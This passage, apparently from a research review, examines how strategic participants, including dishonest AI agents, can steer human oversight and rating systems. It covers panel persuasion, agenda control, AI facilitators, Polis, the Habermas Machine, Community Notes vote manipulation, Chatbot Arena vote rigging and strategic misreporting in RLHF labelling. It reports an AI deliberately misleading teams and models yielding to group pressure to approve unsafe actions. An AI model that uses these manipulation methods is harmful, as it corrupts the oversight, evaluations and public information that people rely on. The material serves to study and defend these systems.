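| Psychological theory | 12 | 12% |

The first result is good evidence that the attacker harmed the teams, but the second could easily be chance. These probabilities do not measure how many points the teams lost, since even a small loss can produce strong evidence if it is consistent. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant, which suggests that the harm depended on how well the attacker understood the team.

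This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring steering because it compares the same teams with an honest AI and then a dishonest one. But the honest rounds always came first, so tiredness or a change in the questions could explain part of the fall. Randomly assigning some teams an honest assistant for all 25 rounds would have ruled that out.

The students learned to distrust the AI and gave its answers fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent the damage. The teams also did not learn to rely more on their best human player. When the researchers gave four language models the record of the same games and asked them to divide the points, the models' scores also fell significantly under attack, so letting one of these models decide whom to trust would not have solved the problem.

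After every trivia round, the attacker and the students learned who had been right. This helped the attacker predict whom the students would trust, but it was also how the students realized they were being misled. Real oversight rarely provides such feedback. Overseers who judge whether a model will be safe after release, for example, may wait months to learn that a colleague misled them, if they ever do.

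### One agent or several

An AI agent is easy to copy, so an operator who can place one on a panel may be able to place more. In DeGroot's model, three members of a ten-member panel who hold the same fixed position would pull the others 83% of the way to it in five rounds, compared with 41% for one such member. The three would also cast three votes instead of one.

The experimental evidence on the number of agents is less clear. In the 2025 paper by Yan and colleagues, psychological safety was 0.88 standard deviations below the all-human level when one person faced two contrarian agents, compared with 0.67 below when two people faced one. The effect on discussion quality was statistically significant with one agent but not with two, although fewer people took part in the two-agent groups and the estimates were less precise. The second agent also replaced a person, so the comparison cannot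 separate the effect of adding an AI from the effect of losing a human ally.

The evidence that several agents can shift a group comes from Chen and colleagues and from Lee and Lee, and in each study all the agents ran on the same model. If a company gave three seats to agents built on the same model, their three votes might mostly reflect one point of view. This could happen by accident, without any strategic participant, and the humans on the panel might still take the agents' agreement as confirmation.

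A group can also influence its AI members. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six of the leading models it tested conformed to other participants' reported answers. Conformity increased as the number of other participants rose to five, then changed little. The models often accepted an answer close in meaning to their own but almost never accepted one far from it, as the bounded confidence model would predict.

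Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, found a similar weakness in safety tests. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests in which a single teammate pressed them to take an unsafe shortcut. In larger teams, pressure from several members made models approve unsafe actions more often. An honest AI overseer that resists one strategic participant may therefore still give way to a group of them.

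## How much can the facilitator or summariser steer?

A facilitator who has no vote can still decide a result, because she chooses what the others vote on and in what order. Suppose three overseers are choosing between a full release of a model, access for paying customers only, and no release. They rank the options from best to worst:

- Grace: full release, paid access, no release
- Hal: paid access, no release, full release
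- Ines: no release, full release, paid access

Ines would prefer no release, but thinks that if the model comes out, outside researchers should be able to inspect it. Voting on two options at a time produces what political scientists call a majority cycle, in which full release beats paid access, paid access beats no release, and no release beats full release, each by two votes to one.

The chair puts two options to a vote, then puts the winner against the third. Whichever option she holds back for the second vote wins. If she wants a full release, she lets paid access beat no release first, and full release then beats paid access. She can get either of the other results in the same way, even though everyone votes honestly. She can also change the result by leaving an option off the ballot. If she leaves off paid access, no release wins.

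Overseers who know the voting order and each other's preferences can look ahead. When the chair holds back full release, Hal can see that if paid access wins the first round, the final result will be the one he likes least. So he votes for no release, which wins both rounds. But a chair who expects this can hold back paid access instead, and overseers who reason the same way will then choose full release.

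The chair's power depends on the cycle. If Ines ranked paid access second, all three overseers would have single-peaked preferences along the line from full release to no release, and paid access would win whatever the order of the votes.

### McKelvey's theorem

Cycles are much harder to avoid when options vary along two or more dimensions, as budgets with several lines do. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved that a chain of majority votes can then lead from any option to any other, unless there is an option that no other can beat, which almost never happens. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can therefore get any result she wants if they vote honestly. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the proof to many more kinds of preference and showed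 that the chain can end at an option that is worse for everybody than the one it started from.

For example, suppose the three overseers have 100 hours of safety testing to divide among three risks, and each cares only about the hours spent on one of them. They start with 33 hours for each risk, and the chair proposes one change at a time:

33, 33, 33 → 50, 50, 0 → 0, 51, 49 → 1, 0, 50 → 2, 1, 0

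Two of the three overseers gain at every step, so every change passes. After four votes, all three have less testing than they started with, and 97 hours go unused.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* why real chairs have less power than this. The overseers in the example accept a proposal to gain one extra hour, without considering where later votes will lead. Many parliaments also require the last vote to include the original option. Under that rule, all three overseers would choose the equal split they began with over 2, 1, 0.

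The theorem also puts no limit on how many votes the chair may need. To estimate that number, Feld and colleagues treat each voter's ideal result as a point on a plane and assume that voters prefer options closer to it. A median line is any line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, no other option can beat that point. Otherwise, the smallest circle that touches all of them, called the yolk, marks the centre of opinion.

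Because of this geometry, one vote can move the result away from the centre by at most the yolk's diameter. If two risk scales run from 0 to 10 and the yolk is half a point in diameter, moving the result five points from the centre takes at least ten votes. A chair can more easily pull an extreme proposal back towards the centre than push a moderate one outwards.

### What AI facilitators did to a charity budget

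Most facilitators have no formal power to order votes, but they choose which proposals to repeat and when to suggest that the group has agreed. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured how AI facilitators affect live discussions (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*). They recruited 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, and put them in groups of three to help divide a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities.

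In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes, and privately divided the budget again. Groups whose members ended with more similar divisions had more weight in the final donation. Participants knew when an AI was present, unlike those in the experiments with undisclosed AI members.

In the first study, 204 people tried facilitators built on three different language models. The second study, of 675 people, is more useful here because each group had one round without a facilitator as well as rounds with each of two AI facilitators, in random order. One facilitator mainly summarised the discussion. The other looked for problems such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and responded with questions.

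| | No facilitator | Summariser | Questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in consensus score (0–100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Change in share for Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Facilitator's share of all words | – | 59% | 48% |
| "I felt heard" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly changed how much consensus rose. Many groups already agreed almost completely after talking without a facilitator, so consensus had little room to rise further. But both facilitators reduced the average share that participants gave to the Global Fund for Women, which affected the real donation.

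Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. The summariser had instructions not to suggest allocations or introduce ideas, and the questioner had instructions not to lead or persuade. The shifts are therefore not steering in the sense used here, although Parisi and colleagues call them "algorithmic steering". The shifts do show that a facilitator can affect a result without trying to. A facilitator with a goal might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test one.

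The researchers designed the study to measure consensus and describe their analysis of allocations as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, so about one would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The differences for the Global Fund for Women are stronger evidence, with p-values below 0.001, but the result still needs a study designed to test it. The experiment had no human facilitators, who might have caused similar shifts.

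Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. In one transcript from the first study, a participant proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to one for orphans. Another suggested 50%, 50% and nothing, but offered to change. The facilitator restated both proposals, and the first participant said that 50% each would be fine too. The facilitator then proposed 50/50/0 to the group and invited anyone to argue for the orphans' charity. All three participants accepted the split within about half a minute. They might have chosen it anyway, but the facilitator had turned one person's tentative suggestion into the proposal the group was asked to accept. If Parisi and colleagues are right, a strategic participant would not need to control the facilitator, because any member's extreme proposal could gain weight when an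 apparently neutral voice repeated it.

Participants significantly preferred the facilitated rounds, and many said that the AI had made sure everyone was heard. Yet they did not take more equal turns in those rounds. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators shifted allocations. The survey supports this only indirectly, since it had no question about trust and participants rated the rounds almost the same with or without a facilitator. Even so, an organiser who relied on participants' approval to detect a biased facilitator would probably have missed these shifts. The order of comments can also affect approval. Enríquez and colleagues cite a study in which people felt better represented, and thought the process fairer, when they saw views similar to their own before different ones.

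### How Polis chooses what people see

Polis, which Anthropic used for its public constitution, has no facilitator talking to the group, and the organiser and the software do much of a facilitator's work instead. The table shows where participants and operators (the organiser of a conversation and the developers of the software) can influence the result.

| Step | Participant's influence | Operator's influence |
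|---|---|---|
| The organiser writes opening statements | None | Subjects and wording |
| Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass | Their votes | Whom to invite and whether to require a login |
| Participants add statements of up to 140 characters | New subjects and wording | Which statements to accept, reject or add |
| The software chooses each person's next statement | Earlier votes, which change the odds | The formula for the odds |
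| The software groups people who vote alike and reports where the groups agree | Their votes and when they cast them | The method and the number of groups it allows |

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined the voting records of 119 Polis conversations. In a typical conversation, the organisers wrote 23 statements before voting began. In the conversations that Gelauff could classify by type, participants submitted 37,366 statements in total, and organisers rejected 45% of them. A few very large conversations dominate that total, and the typical conversation had a much lower rejection rate. Polis does not tell participants whether the organiser accepted their statements.

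An organiser could use this power to remove unwelcome opinions, but Gelauff's data suggest that most did not. People passed more often than usual on statements that had received at least ten votes before the organiser rejected them, but did not disagree with them significantly more, as one would expect if organisers were mostly removing unclear or irrelevant statements.

The choice of the next statement matters most when there are more statements than anyone will read. In conversations of that kind, the typical participant voted on only 15% of the statements available. The software gives each statement a priority, which determines its chance of being next:

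priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received, and a and p are the adjusted shares of those votes that are agreements and passes. E is higher for statements that separate the opinion groups, and the last term favours new statements. The formula strongly favours agreement over disagreement. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one with the same E that everyone disagreed with, and after 30 votes the ratio is 961.

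Early votes therefore affect what later participants see, even though Polis does not show a running total beside each statement. A statement whose only vote is a pass has a sixteenth of the priority it would have if that vote were an agreement. It still ranks above an equally divisive older statement on which 20 people have split evenly, because the formula favours new statements. One early vote cannot hide a statement, but Gelauff warns that several early passes can keep most people from seeing it for a long time.

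Between March 2025 and July 2026, a programming error stopped the software from following this formula, so all statements had roughly the same chance of appearing. Organisers who relied on the documentation would have been wrong about how their consultation worked.

Polis uses each person's votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, then puts people who are close together in the same opinion group. It always looks for between two and five groups, so it can never find just one. Each calculation starts from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the final groups. When Gelauff grouped the final votes afresh, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The grouping matters because organisers often define consensus as agreement across groups. Anthropic's organisers did, so a different grouping could have produced a different constitution.

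A participant's strongest influence may come from writing statements. Polis assumes that authors agree with their own statements and automatically records their agreement. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their real views and estimated that 18.5% of the statements with enough data contradicted those views. Some authors may have been testing an idea they opposed. A strategic participant could do the same to steer the result, and the voting record would look the same.

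### How the Habermas Machine writes a common statement

The Habermas Machine writes the statements itself. It works with groups of up to five people, who never talk to one another directly (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*).

| Step | Participant's influence | Operator's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant writes a short opinion | What they say and how clearly | The question |
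| A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32 | Only through their opinion | The model, its training and its instructions |
| A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects the best | Only through their opinion | The predictions, the voting rule and the number of drafts selected |
| Participants rank the selected drafts | Their ranking | The voting rule |
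| Participants criticise the winner, and the models draft and select revised versions | Their criticism | How the models use criticism |
| Participants rank the revisions, then choose between the old winner and the new one | Their rankings and final choice | When to stop |

The system can combine rankings with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts and has a rule for resolving cycles. Because it considers all the drafts together, nobody can choose the winner by changing the order of votes, as the chair could with Grace, Hal and Ines. The operator can still shape the agenda in the earlier steps, because participants never see a draft that the first model didn't write or that the second model predicted they would dislike. The original system prevented exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to ensure that the drafts covered a range of views.

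The predictions act as votes that participants have not cast. If the second model's predictions are less accurate for some people, perhaps because they write in non-standard English, those people have less influence on which drafts are kept. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so they can correct any errors.

The operator can also change the result through the instructions given to the drafting model. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested this on a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. They took the agents' opinions from ten deliberations and changed only the instructions to the model that combined them into a consensus statement. Telling the model to be specific raised the average score for how easily someone could act on the statement from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5, according to one AI judge, and from 1.4 to 2.9 according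 to another. The judges disagreed sharply about which version represented the agents better. One preferred the specific version in 26% of its clear verdicts, the other in 87%. The test was small and used AI judges.

A participant has fewer ways to steer the result than the operator. The most obvious is to write a false opinion, which affects both the drafts and the predicted rankings. Participants can also rank the selected drafts dishonestly, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that this will sometimes benefit them when there are at least three drafts. Criticism may be another way to steer. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements gave majority and minority views about their fair weight, but that the revised ones gave minority views too much. If that pattern held for insincere views, a strategic participant could gain influence by objecting.

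Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Tessler and colleagues say that the system assumes people state their preferences sincerely, and that false opinions could produce a statement that misrepresents the group's common ground. They expect the system's complexity to make the effects of dishonesty hard to predict, which might hinder a first attempt at manipulation. But they warn that some people may learn to manipulate the result by using the system repeatedly. They call for researchers to test the system by attacking it, find ways to detect insincere opinions, and design rules that reward honesty.

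### Should AI write the agreement or only find it?

AI mediation has measurable benefits. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants in the original Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues add that the machine took seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and that groups were less divided afterwards. Participants rarely reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Enríquez and colleagues cite another experiment, in which an AI's suggested rephrasings improved mutual understanding between people arguing about politics without changing their views on policy.

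But a group may become less divided because its members have found common ground, or because a well-written draft has persuaded them. Enríquez and colleagues therefore distinguish between AI that finds agreement among statements people have written and AI that writes the statement itself. They favour the first because the second risks replacing human deliberation. They also cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the contributions. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, might have objected too. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus.

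Defenders of AI drafting can reply that it finds compromises nobody in the group had thought of, and that participants still vote on the result. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that an operator could use different instructions to make the Habermas Machine describe where people disagree instead of seeking consensus.

Polis leaves all the writing to people, yet its operators still have a great deal of influence. But outsiders can check much of what happened. Because many organisers publish the individual votes, Gelauff could compare accepted statements with rejected ones and regroup the voters. An AI-written statement is harder to check this way because the people it summarises never wrote or voted on most of the alternatives. If an operator published the opinions, all the drafts and the predicted rankings, outsiders could at least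 look for views that were lost between the opinions and the final statement.

A statement that everybody accepts may also be too vague to settle anything. Low and colleagues found that the statements that best represented a group tended to be less specific, and Tessler and colleagues worry that seeking approval from very large groups will produce bland ones. All nine members of an oversight panel might endorse "The company should release the model only with appropriate safeguards", including those who want to block the release. Whoever then decides which safeguards are appropriate would have more power over the release than any of the nine.

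## Can a few accounts fake agreement in a live rating system?

Community Notes uses bridging, or agreement between people who usually disagree, to decide which user-written corrections ("notes") X shows to everyone. Contributors rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A note's status can change for two weeks, and notes attract more ratings once X starts showing them, so early ratings affect who judges a note next. AI systems now write many of the notes, so Community Notes is one of the largest live systems in which people judge the work of AI.

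### AI writes and people rate

X announced in July 2025 that it would accept notes from AI systems. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. The first AI writer joined on 2 September, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme. Each AI writer needs its own X account with a verified email address and phone number, and X labels its notes as AI-written. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. The checks cover broken links, abuse, and whether the notes address a post's claims without adding opinion.

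After that, an AI system's hit rate determines how many notes it can write. The hit rate is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

AI's share of the notes grew quickly. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 7.4% of all notes, and X showed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of those by people. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that X showed, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. In June, one system, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. X's own Community Notes team built it, although Miller and colleagues say it follows the same rules as outside writers.

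Raters seem to like AI notes for reasons beyond their quantity. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

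X also gives the most successful AI writers live counts of the ratings on their own notes, broken down by the raters' apparent viewpoint, while the public data appear 48 hours late. The Community Writer checks these counts every minute and withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a strategic AI writer with the same access would know more about how the vote stands than most of the people judging the note.

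In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it using contributors' ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. The AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note. A strategic contributor could therefore try to influence a note's text as well as its rating, but would probably have to present the change as factual.

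A note can influence people even if raters never approve it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly claimed a video of a Boston protest was from 2017. Screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

### How bridging measures agreement

To find notes that appeal to both sides, X's software tries to explain every rating with one formula:

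predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the general level of ratings across the whole site
- i_u, how generous rater u is compared with other raters
- f_u, the rater's viewpoint, which is negative on one side of the main line of disagreement and positive on the other
- f_n, the note's leaning along the same line
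- i_n, the note's score, which is the support that the other terms do not explain

The product f_u·f_n is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they lean in opposite directions, which lowers it. The software estimates the values in the formula from the ratings alone, by finding those that best reproduce them. On X, the resulting viewpoints correspond closely to left and right in politics. X shows a note if its score is above 0.40, its leaning is not too extreme, and it passes some further checks.

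Often, several combinations of values fit the ratings equally well. The software then uses the one with the smallest penalty. For a note, the penalty is 0.15 × i_n² + 0.03 × f_n², where i_n is the note's score and f_n is its leaning, so a high score adds five times as much to the penalty as an equally strong leaning.

Suppose a hypothetical site has a μ of 0.2, every rater's i_u is 0.1, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If everyone in the +1 camp rates a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the note's score i_n and leaning f_n must add up to the remaining 0.7. A score of 0.7 with no leaning has a penalty of 0.074. A score of 0.1 with a leaning of 0.6 fits just as well, with a penalty of only 0.012. The leaning therefore accounts for most of the support, and the score stays close to 0.1.

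If both camps rate the note helpful, its score has to rise to account for the support, because any leaning that raises the prediction for one camp lowers it for the other. The table shows the results for a note with 100 ratings, assuming that 100 is the site's average and that the raters' viewpoints are already settled.

| +1 camp | −1 camp | Share "helpful" | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 helpful | No ratings | 100% | 0.11 |
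| 50 helpful | 50 not helpful | 50% | 0.17 |
| 90 helpful | 10 not helpful | 90% | 0.17 |
| 90 helpful | 10 helpful | 100% | 0.50 |
| 50 helpful | 50 helpful | 100% | 0.61 |

The second and third rows show why bridging resists crude vote-stuffing. A much larger share of "helpful" ratings, all from the same camp, doesn't change the score, although it would have raised the mean rating from 0.5 to 0.9. But the first and fourth rows differ by only ten ratings from the other camp, and their scores are 0.11 and 0.50. Because support from the other camp raises the score so much, a strategic participant has a strong reason to fake it.

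### Pushing a weak note over the threshold

A few accounts could fake agreement because the software infers viewpoint only from past ratings, so it cannot distinguish a conservative from someone who has rated notes as a conservative would. One operator could give several false accounts different rating histories and then have them all support the same note, which the formula would treat as agreement between opponents. Polis also groups people by how they have voted, so it may have a similar weakness.

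*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), which researchers from Stanford and X presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how serious the problem is. The study used X's real ratings up to January 2025 but did not interfere with the live site. In a simulation, 100 false accounts acquired apparent viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings each note less than two weeks old would need to pass the 0.40 threshold.

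| Notes with an original score below | Passed with fewer than 10 extra ratings, viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | The same, viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study found that fewer than 10 ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold, assuming false accounts could take any viewpoint found among real raters. With the narrower range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached, the figure was 7.0%. As with the panel of nine, a strategic participant has the most power when the honest result is close. Notes already near the threshold were much more vulnerable, while notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from an attack of this size.

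The study also found that rating a note "not helpful" can occasionally raise its score. This happens when the software accounts for the low rating by estimating a stronger leaning in the note, then raises the score to fit the other ratings. A safeguard that checked only for suspicious "helpful" ratings would miss such a case.

Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining ten accounts with verified phone numbers. They tested only the system's core formula and assumed that no one else reacted. On the live site, a note that gained helpful status would attract new raters, who might vote it back down. X also checks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The four-rating requirement offers little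 protection against accounts that already appear to come from both sides. The other two safeguards become more effective when an operator reuses the same accounts on many notes.

Some of the study's other simplifications probably made manipulation look harder than it is. For example, it used an approximate method to find the smallest number of ratings needed, so the true minimum may sometimes be lower.

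X responded by adding a safeguard. Contributors often rate notes they happen to find, so an organised group can choose its targets. X also asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and its software now calculates a second score from those requested ratings alone. It withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked only 1% of accounts about any given note, an operator would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence, and the estimated cost would rise from about $30 to about $3,000. These estimates come from the researchers' cost model, not from a test of the working safeguard.

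X now also looks for coordination between a note's writer and its raters. According to Social Media Today, unusually correlated ratings no longer help a note reach helpful status, and the software treats them as if they came from one user.

### Hiding a good note

A safeguard that withholds suspicious notes does not help when someone is trying to keep a good note hidden. Hiding a note may be easier than getting one shown, because most notes never reach the threshold anyway.

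*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published Community Notes code on simulated raters and notes. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, in patterns that matched the real data. The researchers decided in advance which notes were truly helpful, so they could count the software's mistakes. Even when every rater was honest and opinion was not polarised, the software failed to publish 30 to 40% of the helpful notes.

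They then made some raters dishonest. These raters behaved normally, except that they usually rated helpful notes with a particular leaning "not helpful". When about 20% of all raters were dishonest, the software published none of the targeted helpful notes. The share of all targeted notes that it published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while notes with the opposite leaning were almost unaffected. Hiding 90% of the targeted helpful notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, with fewer needed when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

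The software has a filter that ignores raters whose judgments agree with the final outcomes less than two thirds of the time. In a related simulation, where the dishonest raters attacked helpful notes of every kind, the filter worked well until the dishonest raters made up about 12% of all raters. Beyond that point, they changed the outcomes used to check their reliability enough that their own ratings no longer looked wrong.

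A share of 5 to 20% would be far more than a few accounts on the real site. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) cites X's figure of about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, so even 5% would be 65,000 people. But the simulation scattered dishonest raters across the notes at random, whereas a real group can all rate the same note. On a note with 20 ratings, four accounts make up 20%. Four accounts could not defeat the filter across the whole site, but they might not need to if their goal is to change the result on one note.

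Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging contributors to rate notes from every side and watching for a sudden drop in published notes with one leaning. The second measure requires classifying notes independently of the software, because its own estimates of their leaning become less accurate under attack.

### Five accounts in an election

Indicator found a real group that was far smaller than the ones in the simulation. During the 2024 British general election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. Indicator could not establish who was behind the effort.

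An unusually high proportion of the notes the five accounts targeted lost their helpful status. This suggests that a handful of accounts can influence results on the live system, but it does not show how much these five contributed. Other raters may have turned against the same notes, as often happens with political subjects, and there was no comparison group in which the five voted honestly. Some of their objections were correct, and some of the notes stayed up anyway.

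Outsiders can look for such groups because X publishes its code and ratings. Attackers can use the same information to study the formula and estimate where accounts and notes stand. Meta first built its own version of Community Notes on X's code and now combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). But de la Fuente and colleagues note that neither Meta nor TikTok publishes its algorithm or ratings. Both attackers and people trying to detect attacks would therefore know less about those systems.

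### Votes that rank AI models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the public votes on AI models on Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A public leaderboard combines the votes into a score for each model, and a high place on it is valuable publicity for a developer.

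The leaderboard doesn't use bridging, so its main protection against a strategic voter is that she doesn't know which models she is judging. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found this protection weak. Models have recognisable writing styles, and fairly simple software could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. A developer can recognise its own model even more easily.

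Small numbers of votes matter because the leading models' scores are often close. On the scale that chess players use for their ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

A model with a 10-point lead over another beats it only 51.4% of the time, so a modest number of false votes can reverse their order. The researchers tested this offline with about 1.7 million real votes, assuming that the strategic voter recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to be present.

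| Change in the target model's rank | False votes | Prompts the voter had to submit |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker has to submit many more prompts than votes because the site chooses the models, and the target rarely appears. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can change the target's rank without waiting for it to appear, by voting on other models, because the site calculates all the scores together. By using those votes too, a simulated attacker needed only hundreds of votes to improve a model's position. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary votes raised a model by one place, while rigged votes raised it by 15. The 14-place difference directly measures steering, although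 it required far more votes than one person could comfortably cast by hand.

Rankings this close can be fragile even when everyone votes honestly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of votes can change which models lead, and that leaderboards for images, web design and search have the same problem. A developer or regulator who treats first and second place as meaningfully different may be relying on a few visitors' choices.

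Both research teams warned Chatbot Arena's operators in 2024, before publishing. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a rule that discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. The operators worked with the first team to add further defences, including logins and tests that check whether a visitor is human. They said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

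The first team also tested a way to detect dishonest voters by comparing each visitor's choices with those of the public. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking on those votes. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the copiers, because their votes followed the false order. Larger alterations caught more of them but also made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. The researchers concluded that no defence could completely stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire many real people to vote.

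## Can one person's feedback change a model for everyone?

A false vote on Chatbot Arena can change a model's rank without changing the model. In preference tuning, labellers' ratings change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

### How ratings become a reward

Preference tuning usually starts with comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which is software that scores answers, so that its scores reproduce the labellers' choices as closely as possible. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

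chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

This is the chess formula from the leaderboard in different units. If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, labellers should choose A 73% of the time, and if it is 5 points higher, more than 99%. The developer therefore infers how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it. The last step in RLHF is to train the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

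The reward model is usually trained without information about who made each choice, so it combines the views of people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that such a model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of labellers who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that labellers compare every pair equally often.

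Suppose five labellers compare four answers. Three rank the answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and two rank them B, A, C, D. The table shows what happens if one of the two who prefer B pretends that A is the worst.

| Answer | Borda count if everyone is honest | Borda count after one lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 73% |
| B | 80% | 80% |
| C | 33% | 40% |
| D | 0% | 7% |

The lie makes B the top answer and is fairly safe, because C and D are too unpopular to win. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward this kind of lie, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that labellers have an incentive to misreport.

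A labeller might even have a sympathetic reason to do so. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a company tunes a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain, but comparisons record only which answer each person prefers, not how much it matters to them. The researchers prove that no method using comparisons alone can always identify the answer with the greatest average benefit.

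### One liar in the worst case

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues ask how much damage one strategic labeller could do. They assume that each labeller values an answer as a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that each labeller rates a separate, fixed set of examples. They examine a published method that estimates each labeller's weights and picks the behaviour with the highest average value.

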